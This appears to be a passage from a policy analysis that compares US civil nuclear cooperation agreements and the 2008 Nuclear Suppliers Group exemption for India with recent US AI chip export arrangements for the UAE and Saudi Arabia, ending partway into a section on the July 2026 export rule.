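| Is it published? | Other suppliers and later buyers can see what the access cost. | Yes, though part of the accompanying proliferation assessment is classified. |
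| Is it binding? | A later government on either side cannot treat it as a statement of intent. | Yes, in law. |
| Does a third party inspect? | Neither the seller nor the buyer is the only judge of compliance. | Yes, the IAEA, with powers that depend on the buyer's safeguards agreements. |
| Does continued supply depend on it? | The buyer has something to lose after the first delivery. | Yes, through separate export licences and a cut-off after a breach, which the president can waive. |
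| Is it reversible? | The supplier can recover what it delivered, or make it useless. | Partly. The United States can demand the return of material and equipment, but not of knowledge. |

The right to demand the return of exported items is probably the weakest of these protections. The United States would be making that demand of a government that had just tested a bomb or ended its safeguards agreement, and a reactor that has run for years is radioactive and hard to move. The right may serve mainly to settle in advance who is at fault. A threat to stop supplying fuel is more practical if the buyer cannot quickly find another source.

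### The Emirati agreement of 2009

Standard consent rights cover only material and equipment with an American connection. A buyer could still build an enrichment plant with its own technology, use its own uranium and stay within the 123 agreement. The agreement with the UAE, signed in May 2009 and in force that December, ruled this out. The UAE promised not to have enrichment or reprocessing facilities anywhere on its territory, whoever supplied them. If the UAE breaks this promise, the United States may end cooperation and demand the return of what it supplied. The UAE also had to bring the Additional Protocol into force, which it did in December 2010, before the United States would license exports under the agreement.

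President Obama told Congress that the agreement could serve as a model for the region. In 2010 a State Department spokesman called it "the gold standard", and the term came to mean a commitment not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Many people now use the term to include the Additional Protocol as well.

In return for its restraint, the UAE received what trade lawyers would call a most-favoured-nation clause. The UAE's terms are to be "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those the United States gives other states in the Middle East, and it may ask to amend the agreement if one of them gets a better deal, according to a November 2026 Congressional Research Service study reported by the Jewish Telegraphic Agency.

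The Emirati agreement gives the demand for equal terms a legal basis. The clause gives Washington a reason to refuse the UAE's neighbours, but if Washington does concede to one of them, the UAE could also drop its renunciation, even though it was the one Middle Eastern partner that had accepted the strictest terms.

### How far later agreements kept to the standard

After an internal review, the Obama administration announced in December 2013 that it would decide separately for each partner whether to seek the renunciation. Vietnam's 2014 agreement does not ban enrichment or reprocessing, and includes only a statement in the preamble that Vietnam intends to buy its fuel on international markets. Some members of Congress were unhappy with the agreement, but Congress did not pursue a resolution against it, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Of the 26 agreements in force, only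 those with the UAE and Taiwan meet the gold standard, according to Menton's 2026 Carnegie Endowment commentary, *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*.

The agreement between South Korea and the United States, in force since 2015, lets South Korea enrich uranium to just under 20 percent if a joint commission agrees. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that opposes the Saudi deal, reports that the United States long opposed such enrichment but reversed its position in November 2025, and that the two governments are now negotiating the scope of a Korean programme that would not use American technology.

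The requirement for stronger inspections lasted longer. Menton writes that the United States has required its nuclear partners to adopt the Additional Protocol since the George W. Bush administration. Argentina and Brazil are the only current partners without the protocol, and they have a regional inspection system that works with the IAEA. Congress put some of this practice into law in 2019. If a new partner does not apply the protocol, the president must report on how the agreement serves American security and then wait 90 days before sending the agreement to Congress.

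The 2009 agreement set a precedent in one region and for one buyer's rights, but it was a poor template elsewhere. Negotiators kept to the renunciation longest in the Middle East, where they were most worried about proliferation. For years the United States insisted on it with Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and both sets of talks stalled.

### The Saudi agreement

The United States dropped both conditions for Saudi Arabia. The two countries' energy ministers signed a 30-year agreement in July 2026, after more than a decade of talks, and President Trump sent it to Congress on 24 August. It does not require Saudi Arabia to renounce enrichment and reprocessing or to adopt the Additional Protocol.

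The text requires the two governments to complete a two-year joint study and then agree in writing before any enrichment. Any plant using American technology could enrich uranium to at most 5 percent, or 20 percent after a further study. Enriching to 20 percent takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The Arms Control Association notes that the United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a state without nuclear weapons. Menton expects the study to delay a decision on enrichment, because Saudi Arabia has no power reactor and would find it cheaper to buy fuel. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has also said there is no near-term reason to enrich there.

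Inspection is the more immediate difference. In place of the Additional Protocol, the United States and Saudi Arabia negotiated a bilateral safeguards agreement for the IAEA to carry out. It gives inspectors access to "covered sites", where Saudi Arabia carries out work under the American agreement. Inspectors must give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. Uranium mining that Saudi Arabia does alone appears not to be covered, and inspectors apparently gain no right to visit undeclared places elsewhere. The ordinary safeguards under the NPT still apply.

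Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has called the inspection provisions satisfactory, according to WPXI's *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*, an Associated Press report. His judgement carries weight because his inspectors would do the work. With frequent access to known sites, they could tell whether anyone had diverted American-supplied uranium. Critics are also concerned about secret plants elsewhere, which such access cannot rule out and which the Additional Protocol is meant to address. That risk matters here because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said that Saudi Arabia would follow if Iran built a bomb.

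On the checklist above, the Saudi agreement is binding and has a third-party inspector, but it is only partly published. Two side letters, which may hold the most important terms, are classified, and the administration has refused requests from senators of both parties to release them. The Wall Street Journal reported that if the study goes against an American-built plant, after ten years Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium on its own or with another supplier. Other buyers and suppliers cannot tell what Washington conceded or what it got in return.

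The promise not to pass supplies on also has a practical weakness, because a government can sign it in good faith and still have few legal means to stop a company from breaking it. According to the administration's own proliferation assessment, Saudi Arabia lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations.

The agreement may also conflict with the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under a rule adopted in 2011, a buyer of enrichment or reprocessing technology should have the Additional Protocol in force or, until then, apply other appropriate safeguards in cooperation with the IAEA, including a regional arrangement. The Arms Control Association considers the Saudi terms a departure from this rule. Washington could reply that IAEA-run safeguards fit the second option, but "until then" suggests that the buyer plans to adopt the protocol, which Saudi Arabia has refused to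 do. The guidelines are not binding, and no enrichment technology has been exported yet. Exporting it without the protocol in force would be a much clearer breach than the agreement itself.

Defenders say refusal would have sent the business to less demanding suppliers. Saudi Arabia has long said it could turn to China or Russia, according to Cyprus Mail's *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026), and it has sought reactor bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies. The threat is credible for reactors but much less so for enrichment, since neither Russia nor China has shown much interest in exporting that technology, and Russia prefers to sell fuel for the life of its reactors. Competition may therefore justify softer terms on reactors, but it is a weaker reason to open a path to enrichment.

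In early December 2026 the agreement was close to clearing Congress. The review period ends on 13 December, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency. Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey planned to force a Senate vote against the deal before then, and aides from both parties expected a close result, but Merkley acknowledged that the House could not vote in time. Once the period ends, the two governments still have to exchange diplomatic letters. Trump has insisted that Saudi Arabia first join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, although the agreement's text does not require this. Democrats won both chambers in November, and the new Congress could use legislation, oversight and budgets to make implementation difficult, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026).

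If the Saudi agreement takes effect, it will be the first serious test of the Emirati parity clause. The UAE could point out that Saudi Arabia gave up neither enrichment nor reprocessing. The United States could answer that the Saudi terms are stricter in other ways, since they include a bilateral safeguards agreement and commit the buyer to a list of "qualified suppliers", intended to favour American firms, while the Emirati agreement has neither requirement. The clause's wording, "scope and effect", leaves room for both arguments. An Emirati request to enrich would be strong evidence that an exception for one country had weakened another's commitment. If the UAE keeps its renunciation, the evidence would be harder to interpret, because the country may simply not want to enrich.

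### The dispute over civil cooperation and weapons programmes

*Spreading Temptation*, a 2009 article in International Security by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, challenged the assumption behind these agreements that attaching terms to civil nuclear trade can make it safe. Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received more of them were more likely to start weapons programmes or obtain weapons, after allowing for other influences such as wealth and military threats. The link was stronger for countries that faced security threats. He argues that civil aid trains scientists and supplies equipment, which makes a bomb cheaper and more tempting when a threat appears.

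Weapons programmes are rare, so most recipients never start one, even if cooperation greatly increases the relative risk. As an invented example, suppose that a country with no agreements has a 1 in 500 chance of starting a programme in any year, and that cooperation triples it. Over twenty years, the risk would rise from about 4 percent to about 11 percent. Fuhrmann could therefore be right that cooperation makes weapons programmes more likely, even if nearly nine in ten recipients never started one.

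In 2010 the journal published replies by Christoph Bluth, Matthew Kroenig, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor, with a response from Fuhrmann. The hardest problem is that ambition could produce the agreements, rather than the other way round, because a government that already wants the option of a bomb has good reason to seek civil technology. Statistical controls help only as far as they capture that ambition, which governments hide. A count of agreements can also give a training scheme the same weight as a reactor. Kroenig's research suggests a narrower danger, from "sensitive" assistance such as help in building enrichment or reprocessing plants. If he is right, the Saudi path to enrichment matters far more than the sale of reactors.

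Nicholas Miller used a different measure, whether a country had a nuclear energy programme, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (International Security, 2017). He found that countries with programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons than countries without them. Miller accepts that such programmes add technical capacity, but argues that they also attract attention, which makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect, and make sanctions more damaging, because the reactors depend on foreign supplies. The United States used this dependence when it threatened to cut off fuel and equipment for a South Korean reactor.

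The two findings can be reconciled, because a country can sign a cooperation agreement and acquire a research reactor and trained staff without depending on anyone for its electricity. India, for example, took the plutonium for its 1974 test from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Such a buyer gains the capacity that worries Fuhrmann without the dependence that Miller credits with restraining buyers.

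Neither study tests whether strict conditions work. The agreements Fuhrmann studied involve many suppliers, and more than half of the period he covers came before Congress tightened American terms in 1978. A better test would compare similar buyers under strict and loose terms, but terms are not assigned at random. As in Verdier's model, a state with no plans to enrich gives up little by renouncing enrichment, so the UAE's good record is only weak evidence that its promise restrained it.

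The studies are more useful on how a supplier keeps its influence, which differs between reactors and chips. A power reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, so its owner remains vulnerable to a supplier stopping deliveries. A data centre needs electricity and spare parts, but its chips keep working without new deliveries, so a supplier that cannot disable them remotely has less influence over the buyer.

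## The 2008 exemption for India and what followed

The main supplier states formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor supplied for peaceful use only. In September 2008 the NSG, by then 45 governments, exempted India from its central rule at the request of the United States. A month later China agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, which had no exemption. This is the closest precedent for the fear that an exception for one buyer will loosen the rules for others. Enough of the record is public to check whether the exemption caused what followed.

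### The full-scope rule and the first sales against it

Britain called the first meetings in London in 1975, with Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United States and West Germany. France had not signed the NPT and did not want other suppliers telling it what to sell. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, promised that the group would decide by consensus, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*. France also opposed "full-scope" safeguards, meaning IAEA inspections of all of a buyer's nuclear activities. The group's 1978 guidelines did not require them, so a buyer could run an inspected reactor and an uninspected weapons plant at the same time.

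In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the full-scope rule, which barred members from supplying reactors or fuel to a state without nuclear weapons unless the IAEA inspected all nuclear material and facilities there. The NPT recognises only the five states that had tested a device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. India, Pakistan and Israel therefore counted as states without nuclear weapons, and could qualify only by opening their weapons programmes to inspection, which in practice meant giving them up. The rule had support well beyond the supplier states, since NPT members endorsed it at their 1995 conference, according to the group's own history.

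Russia sold to India despite the full-scope rule long before the 2008 exemption. In early 2001 it shipped fuel to Tarapur, where the United States had supplied two reactors but stopped fuelling them after India's 1974 test. Most members had objected at a meeting in December 2000. In *U.S. Deeply Regrets Russian Shipment of Uranium Fuel to India*, the State Department's deputy spokesman, Reeker (2001), called on Russia to cancel the arrangement, without success. That November Russia agreed to build two 1,000-megawatt reactors at Kudankulam in southern India, again over American objections. The Arms Control Association's *Russia, India Conclude Nuclear Reactor Deal* traces the project to a 1988 agreement between India and the Soviet Union, four years before the full-scope rule.

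### What India offered and what it kept back

On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush promised Prime Minister Manmohan Singh that he would seek "full civil nuclear energy cooperation" with India, ask Congress to change American law, and work with allies "to adjust international regimes". In return, India would separate its civil and military nuclear plants and open the civil ones to inspection (Bush and Singh, 2005, *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh*). It would also continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, refrain from transferring enrichment and reprocessing technology to states without it, and follow the export guidelines of the NSG and the Missile Technology Control Regime. India did not commit to ending production of material for bombs, but promised to work with the United States towards a treaty that would do so.

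Washington developed the offer without consulting France or Russia, though it knew both were sympathetic. George Perkovich, in *Global implications of the U.S.-India deal*, attributes the offer to a strategy of building up India as a counterweight to China. Bush told his negotiators that the terms should not constrain India's strategic capabilities. That practically ruled out asking India to stop making bomb material or sign the treaty banning nuclear tests, the two concessions Perkovich thinks would have made the deal easier to defend.

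India then decided which of its plants were civil, a choice its separation plan of March 2006 called "solely an Indian determination" (Ministry of External Affairs, 2006). The plan put 14 power reactors on the civil list and left eight off, including two new 540-megawatt units at Tarapur (Prema, 2006, *N-separation plan tabled in Parliament*). India also kept two breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they consume, exempt from inspection and reserved the right to classify every future reactor itself, but it agreed to shut down CIRUS in 2010.

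The eight reactors left off the list matter because imported uranium can free domestic uranium for military use. If a hypothetical country mines 400 tonnes of uranium a year and its civil reactors need 300, it has 100 tonnes left for military use. If foreign suppliers then fuel the civil reactors, all 400 tonnes become available to the military, even when inspectors can account for every gram of the imported fuel. Perkovich notes that India was short of uranium at the time and that Pakistan had already pointed out this possibility. India could keep its pledge not to divert imported fuel and still make more plutonium for bombs.

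The legal changes took three more years. In December 2006 Congress waived the parts of the Atomic Energy Act that blocked the deal, including the Act's own requirement for full-scope safeguards. The IAEA's board approved an inspection agreement for India's civil nuclear plants on 1 August 2008, leaving the NSG as the main multilateral obstacle.

### The vote in Vienna

Any member could have blocked the exemption. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland proposed amendments at the August 2008 meeting, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Enhancing India's Role in the Global Nonproliferation Regime* (2010). The amendments would have banned sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to India and ended the exemption if India conducted another nuclear test.

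The text included neither condition. American diplomats argued that the group was already negotiating a general limit on enrichment and reprocessing sales, and Ireland settled for recording its understanding that no member intended to sell India such technology. The United States also insisted on leaving out automatic termination after a nuclear test. Instead, the text says members will meet and consult if they think circumstances require it. Because US law has its own cut-off after a test, an Indian test could shut out American companies while leaving Russian and French ones free to continue.

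Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008), members "may transfer" nuclear items to India for use in inspected civil plants, and must tell one another at each annual meeting which transfers they have approved. It describes India's promises as steps "voluntarily taken". It sets no criteria by which Pakistan or Israel could qualify for the same treatment.

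Diplomats and parliamentarians from smaller member states told Perkovich that the sceptics gave way because their leaders and businesses feared penalties from the United States, France, Russia and India. These states would readily have stood with Germany if it had held out, but Germany did not want India to disfavour German firms in state purchasing. Perkovich also blames the order of events. He thinks the other members would probably have pushed for stronger terms if Washington had consulted them before reaching a deal with India. By the time of the vote, each government was choosing between a rule it valued and good relations with the United States and India.

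### Predictions, and the record since

The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008), issued on the day of the vote, called the decision "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". At the NPT's 2010 review conference, some governments worried that exporters would now feel free to ignore rules meant to reward membership of the treaty.

France signed a cooperation agreement with India that September, the United States in October and Russia in December. Russia's covered four more reactors at Kudankulam, and the French company Areva sold India 300 tonnes of uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Russia, India Ink Nuke Cooperation Deal* reports that neither the French nor the Russian fuel contracts required India to return the spent fuel, and that the Russian agreements did not specify what would happen if India tested a nuclear weapon.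 Any plutonium India recovers from that fuel stays under inspection. Still, these omissions are what one would expect if suppliers were competing by offering looser conditions, as in Gheorghe's account of the nuclear market.

By 2025 India had at least fourteen nuclear cooperation agreements, according to the retired Pakistani brigadier Zahir Kazmi. American companies gained the least. India's 2010 liability law lets a plant's operator sue its suppliers after an accident, and by late 2023 no American company had concluded a reactor sale. In 2025 the US Department of Energy allowed the American company Holtec to share designs for a small reactor with Indian partners.

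India also joined three of the four multilateral regimes while remaining outside the NPT: the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017 and the Australia Group in 2018. Its 2016 application to the NSG failed because China and some other members insisted that new members belong to the NPT or that the group first agree on criteria for states outside it. The NSG decides by consensus, the rule that had once reassured France, so these objections were enough to keep India out even though the group let its members trade with it.

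Pakistan asked for the same trading rights as India and did not get them. From 2005, American diplomats had suggested that Pakistan might eventually receive an exemption, but in 2010 European diplomats told China that the NSG would not agree to one. China did not press for a general exemption and supplied the reactors itself.

China had contracted in 1991 to build Pakistan's Chashma-1 reactor, and signed the contract for Chashma-2 on 5 May 2004, shortly before the NSG decided on China's membership. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan 2015) explains that the earlier contract exempted the second reactor from the full-scope rule. On joining, China told the other members that it still owed Pakistan Chashma-2, some research reactors and fuel for them under an older framework agreement. *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* (Hibbs 2011) reports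 that people present recalled China saying it had no intention of selling Pakistan more power reactors.

The October 2008 agreement for Chashma-3 and -4 went beyond that list. When members asked China about it at their 2010 meeting, Chinese officials gave vague assurances that all exports would follow the guidelines. In September 2010 China's Foreign Ministry said the two reactors were based on a 2003 agreement with Pakistan. By that account, they too predated China's membership.

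Most NSG members rejected this claim, according to *China Provides Nuclear Reactors to Pakistan* (Hibbs, 2013). China went ahead, and in 2013 it agreed to supply a larger, 1,000-megawatt design. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026) reports that there are five Chinese reactors at Chashma and that, in the American view, only the first two are consistent with China's commitments.

### Did the exemption cause the sales to Pakistan?

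The exemption caused the later Chashma reactors only if China would otherwise have gone on refusing them. There is evidence from 2006 that it would have. China was reluctant when Pakistan pressed for the two reactors that year, and Pakistani diplomats said at the time that it was waiting to see whether India's deal would pass, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Pakistan Deal Signals China's Growing Nuclear Assertiveness* (2010). The agreement on the reactors came one month after the exemption vote. But China would also have waited if it had already decided to sell and wanted political cover. Its state nuclear company had its own reason to want a contract around then, because work on Chashma-2 was due to end in 2011.

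The exemption must also have influenced Chinese officials' decision to make the sale, not just their later justification of it. In March 2010 they cited political developments in South Asia, including India's exemption, to justify the sale, but by September the ministry was relying on the 2003 agreement. China could have mentioned such a commitment when it joined the group in 2004, but the account it gave then covered nothing beyond Chashma-2. The claim about an older contract therefore looks like a legal argument China adopted late, and the March explanation is probably closer to its actual reasoning.

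The argument also requires that the other members would have resisted more effectively without the exemption, and this is its weakest part. The NSG cannot block a sale, and in 2001, before the exemption existed, Russia ignored the objections of most members. After the exemption, the United States could no longer object without embarrassment. *The Breach* (Hibbs 2010) describes the American deal with India as the precedent that "opened the door for China", and says China could reasonably expect a favour in return for not blocking it. But it also reports that Washington wanted Chinese support for sanctions on Iran and for pressure on North Korea. Those were reasons for a quiet response that had nothing to do with India.

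Russia's conduct is mixed evidence. The 2001 sales show that the rule was already eroding. A second fuel sale to Tarapur, in March 2006, came two and a half years before the vote but was not independent of the American deal. Russia invoked a clause that allows exports to prevent a nuclear hazard, and India defended the purchase by citing Bush's promise to encourage partners to supply Tarapur (Indian Embassy, 2006). American criticism was much milder than in 2001, according to *Concern over Russian plan to sell nuclear reactor fuel* (2006). Any effect of the exemption thus began with its announcement in July 2005, and a comparison of behaviour before and after September 2008 would count some of that effect as earlier erosion.

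Russia, however, waited for the NSG vote before finalizing a deal for four additional reactors at Kudankulam, even though it had a memorandum with India on them by January 2007. Either the full-scope rule still restrained Russia, which had broken it before, or Russia saw no point in defying a rule that was about to change. Both explanations imply that the rule still had some influence just before the group waived it.

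The exemption did not start China's nuclear dealings with Pakistan, and the earlier ones were far worse than the sale of inspected power reactors. In 1982, according to the Pakistani weapons scientist A. Q. Khan, China gave Pakistan enough weapons-grade uranium for two bombs and the blueprint of a bomb it had already tested. But China later tightened its policy. It pledged in 1996 to help only inspected plants, issued export regulations in 1997 and joined the NSG in 2004. Hibbs writes that China kept to the group's rules after joining, despite Pakistan's requests. In the supplier game, this resembles a government for which the benefits of restraint only slightly outweigh the benefits of exporting.

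The exemption probably made it easier for China to approve Chashma-3 and -4, and may have led it to do so sooner. It explains the sales that began in 2013 less well. By then, China was looking for foreign buyers for a new reactor design and had already learned that the other members would do little.

### Was the bargain worth it?

Perkovich's objection goes beyond Pakistan. He describes the NSG as the only cartel created to stop its members from making certain profits, and argues that in 2008 its leading members put their nuclear industries first. States that had given up nuclear weapons saw India, which had refused to, receive the reward they had been promised. On this view, the exemption did harm by changing how governments regard the rules, and much of that harm might never show up as a sale.

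Ashley Tellis, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2023, answers that the non-proliferation regime has survived and that relations between India and the United States have been transformed. Tellis advised the Bush administration and championed the deal, so he is judging his own work, but the record partly supports him. The NSG has not granted another country a similar exemption since. It was evidently still able to tighten its guidelines, because in 2011 it adopted the rule that American diplomats had mentioned to the sceptics, which restricts enrichment and reprocessing sales to NPT members.

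Perkovich, though, has a higher standard in mind than survival. A regime can keep its text and its members while one large supplier openly acts against its central rule, as most of the other members say China has done at Chashma. Tellis is right that the predicted collapse did not happen, but that does not refute the narrower prediction that exporters would feel freer to ignore the rule.

Pakistani critics object to the selectivity. Kazmi argues that developing states now believe access to nuclear technology depends on alignment with Washington, and that each exception becomes a template for the next. Nawal Nawaz of CISS, an Islamabad research institute, expects other states to seek similar entitlements. Both write from Pakistan, which wanted the exemption for itself, and neither names any government except China that has used India's case to justify supplying a state outside the NPT. Their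 complaint about unequal treatment does not depend on such examples, because the exemption was specific to India and Pakistan has never had a published standard to meet.

Hibbs and Perkovich, with their colleague Toby Dalton, proposed such a standard in 2011. The NSG would set criteria that any state without full-scope safeguards could meet to qualify for civil nuclear trade. Perkovich had earlier suggested using only criteria that India would have met before its deal, so that Pakistan could not call them unfair. Opponents objected that any route to nuclear trade for states outside the NPT would further devalue the treaty. The proposal would at least have replaced an exemption for one country with a general rule, but it came three years after the vote, when India no longer needed to accept new conditions.

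Defenders of the deal say it brought India into the nonproliferation rules. Lisa Curtis, writing for the Heritage Foundation, argued in 2010 that control regimes should put stopping the spread of weapons ahead of forcing every state to sign the NPT, and that India's membership would strengthen them. India later became subject to the guidelines of three regimes and accepted wider inspection of its civil plants. But some of the progress predated the deal. India passed its law against trade in weapons of mass destruction shortly before the July 2005 statement, which welcomed it, and its talks with the NSG on export controls had started in 2004. The inspections are better evidence that India made a concession, although the two oldest Tarapur reactors were already under safeguards.

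### Where the precedent fits AI chips

The chip deals most resemble the India exemption in how they came about. In both cases Washington wanted a closer partnership with a country outside the relevant regimes, partly because of China, and negotiated the main terms with that country alone. The substitution problem also applies to chips. A Gulf company that moves its approved work onto American chips could free its Chinese-made chips for work that the American terms forbid, and an audit of the American chips would not detect this.

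The exemption gave China a reason to depart from a commitment it had made to the NSG, and it gave France and Russia a market to enter quickly. Rival suppliers of AI chips are in a different position, because China has made no such commitment on chips and the others mostly cannot sell without American permission.

The biggest difference between the two exceptions is that the NSG voted for India's, while no group of states voted on the July 2026 rule for the UAE. The NSG vote made every member partly responsible for the exemption and opened sales to India for exporters in all member states at the same time. It also let opponents bargain over the terms, though they did so badly, and produced a published text under which members tell one another about their sales to India. Allies had no chance to attach conditions to the UAE rule, but they did not endorse it either. The UAE rule is also easier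 to undo, because the Commerce Department can withdraw the UAE's status by issuing another rule. Ending India's exemption would probably need the agreement of every NSG member, including those that want to sell reactors.

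## Reading the terms of the chip deals

The July 2026 rule on the UAE is the latest of several documents that govern American chips in the Gulf. Microsoft and G42 signed the first in 2024. The US and UAE governments agreed on a framework in May 2025, and export licences followed. The documents have to be read together because the later ones grant most of the access, while most of the promises are in the earlier ones.

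### The agreement between Microsoft and G42

In April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 in return for a minority stake and a board seat for Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. G42 would move its data platform to Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also signed a contract called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the American and Emirati governments are not parties to it, though they advised on the drafting and received assurances.

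Microsoft said in November 2025 that the contract commits both companies to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, technology transfer, data protection and responsible AI. The contract also covers "know your customer" checks, in which a cloud company identifies a client before renting out computing power. Microsoft said it had shown the draft to members of both parties in Congress and changed it in response. In its public descriptions, Microsoft lists the subjects covered but doesn't give the clauses. It mentions auditing standards but doesn't identify an auditor or explain what happens after a breach.

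As long as every shipment of advanced chips to the UAE needed a licence, the US government could enforce such promises itself, because BIS could refuse the next application. The Biden administration granted licences that let Microsoft accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the country. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of another 60,400, to be shipped as newer GB300s. If Microsoft calculated these equivalents by total processing performance (TPP), the two amounts together equal about 26,000 H100s.

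These chips are for Microsoft's own data centres, so an American company with a great deal to lose in the United States holds the hardware and decides who can log in. That is a better safeguard than most promises a foreign buyer could make. Microsoft also plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, whereas in the government deals that followed, the Gulf states promised to invest in the United States.

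### The May 2025 framework

The framework that Presidents Trump and Mohamed bin Zayed announced in Abu Dhabi is known mainly from summaries. The Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* is four paragraphs long. Under the framework, the United States would support a 1-gigawatt AI data centre, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that would have to meet "robust US security standards". The two governments would make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States, and within 30 days they would set up a working group to carry out and monitor the agreement.

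According to a separate Commerce Department statement on the campus, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus and American companies would operate the data centres. The computing power would go only to American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and "approved cloud service providers". The UAE promised strict measures against diversion, and the two governments would work together on customer checks. The statement does not specify who approves a cloud provider or by what standard.

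The deal's best-known number appears in neither text. Reuters, in a story KSL published as *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, cited unnamed sources who said the UAE could be allowed to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year from 2025. The figure is plausible for a project of this size, since 500,000 chips would use about 1 gigawatt at roughly 2 kilowatts each, including cooling and networking. But without a published quantity, nobody outside the two governments can tell whether later approvals stayed within the deal.

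### What the Gulf states promised to invest

The investment terms are clearer than the security terms. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. A full 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would therefore require at least 5 gigawatts in the United States. The published wording sets no deadline, and "finance" could include a loan to a project that would have gone ahead anyway.

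Both governments have connected this pledge to chip access. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the July 2026 rule, it added that the UAE had reaffirmed its commitment to matching investments in American AI infrastructure. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (Al Otaiba, 2025), issued after the first big approval for G42, moved directly from the chips to Emirati investments in American data centres, energy and chip factories. The regulation contains no investment condition, so if investment fell short, recipients would lose access only if Washington decided to act.

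The investment totals are hard to take at face value. The matching pledge supports a wider Emirati commitment to invest $1.4 trillion over ten years, an average of $140 billion a year. The same White House fact sheet puts Emirati direct investment in the United States at $35 billion in 2023. Unless that figure grew nearly thirtyfold in three years, the $1 trillion that BIS cited in July 2026 consisted mostly of pledges. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025) announced a similar Saudi pledge of $600 billion.

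Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, he and others agreed to invest $500 million in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company started by the Trump family, for a 49 percent stake. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that Democrats see a serious conflict of interest and that the White House denies one. No published term of the chip deals refers to this investment, but so much of the agreement is unpublished that other governments have little evidence to rebut the suspicion that the investment influenced it.

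### The November 2025 approvals

In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports to two Gulf companies directly, G42 and Saudi Arabia's state-backed HUMAIN. Each could buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements, which the department did not publish. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration Leaps Forward* reports the department's assurance that BIS was "engaging with the companies" about the requirements and would monitor compliance continuously.

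A batch of 35,000 chips is 7 percent of the annual figure that Reuters had reported for the UAE. Small batches suit a supplier that wants to keep its influence, since the buyer has to handle the first chips well to get more. Delivery also took time. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* reports that the ambassador confirmed in May 2026 that a first batch had arrived. BIS therefore had at most a few months to see how G42 handled these chips before it dropped the company's licence requirement in July.

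In February 2026, between the approval and the first delivery, G42 announced plans to build a system to track the use of its American chips. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that the system would let American policymakers see whether anyone was gaining improper access to G42's clusters. He called it a pilot "on a voluntary basis" (Combs 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*), so G42 could presumably end the pilot without breaking any published rule.

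Saudi Arabia has not received the UAE's later upgrade. It remains in the country groups for which BIS enforces its chip licence requirement, so HUMAIN still needs permission for further purchases. The Saudi arrangement is therefore currently the tighter of the two, even though its conditions are secret.

### The July 2026 rule, clause by clause

The rule's first change has little to do with AI. BIS removed the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4, its lists of countries of concern for chemical and biological weapons and for missiles. An American company can now, for example, take a missile-controlled drone to an Emirati trade show under a licence exception. BIS also lifted restrictions on exports for Emirati missile and drone programmes, and on Americans who support them. According to the Federal Register text, the rule keeps the licence requirements for items on the control list but makes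 more exceptions available.

Next, BIS added the UAE to Country Group A:5, which normally makes a country eligible for the license exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA). The goods STA covers include some military items, commercial satellites and equipment for civil nuclear power. In the UAE, STA is available only to the approved entities listed in Supplement No. 8, not to ordinary Emirati companies, although Commerce officials described the country as joining the European countries, South Korea and India.

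STA eligibility also affects investment. Foreign buyers of some American technology companies must file in advance with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens such purchases for security risks, but investors eligible for STA can be exempt. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), the Emirati government itself may now be exempt from some of these filings. That would partly fulfil the framework's promise of easier investment.

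#### Who may receive chips

The approved list has three parts:

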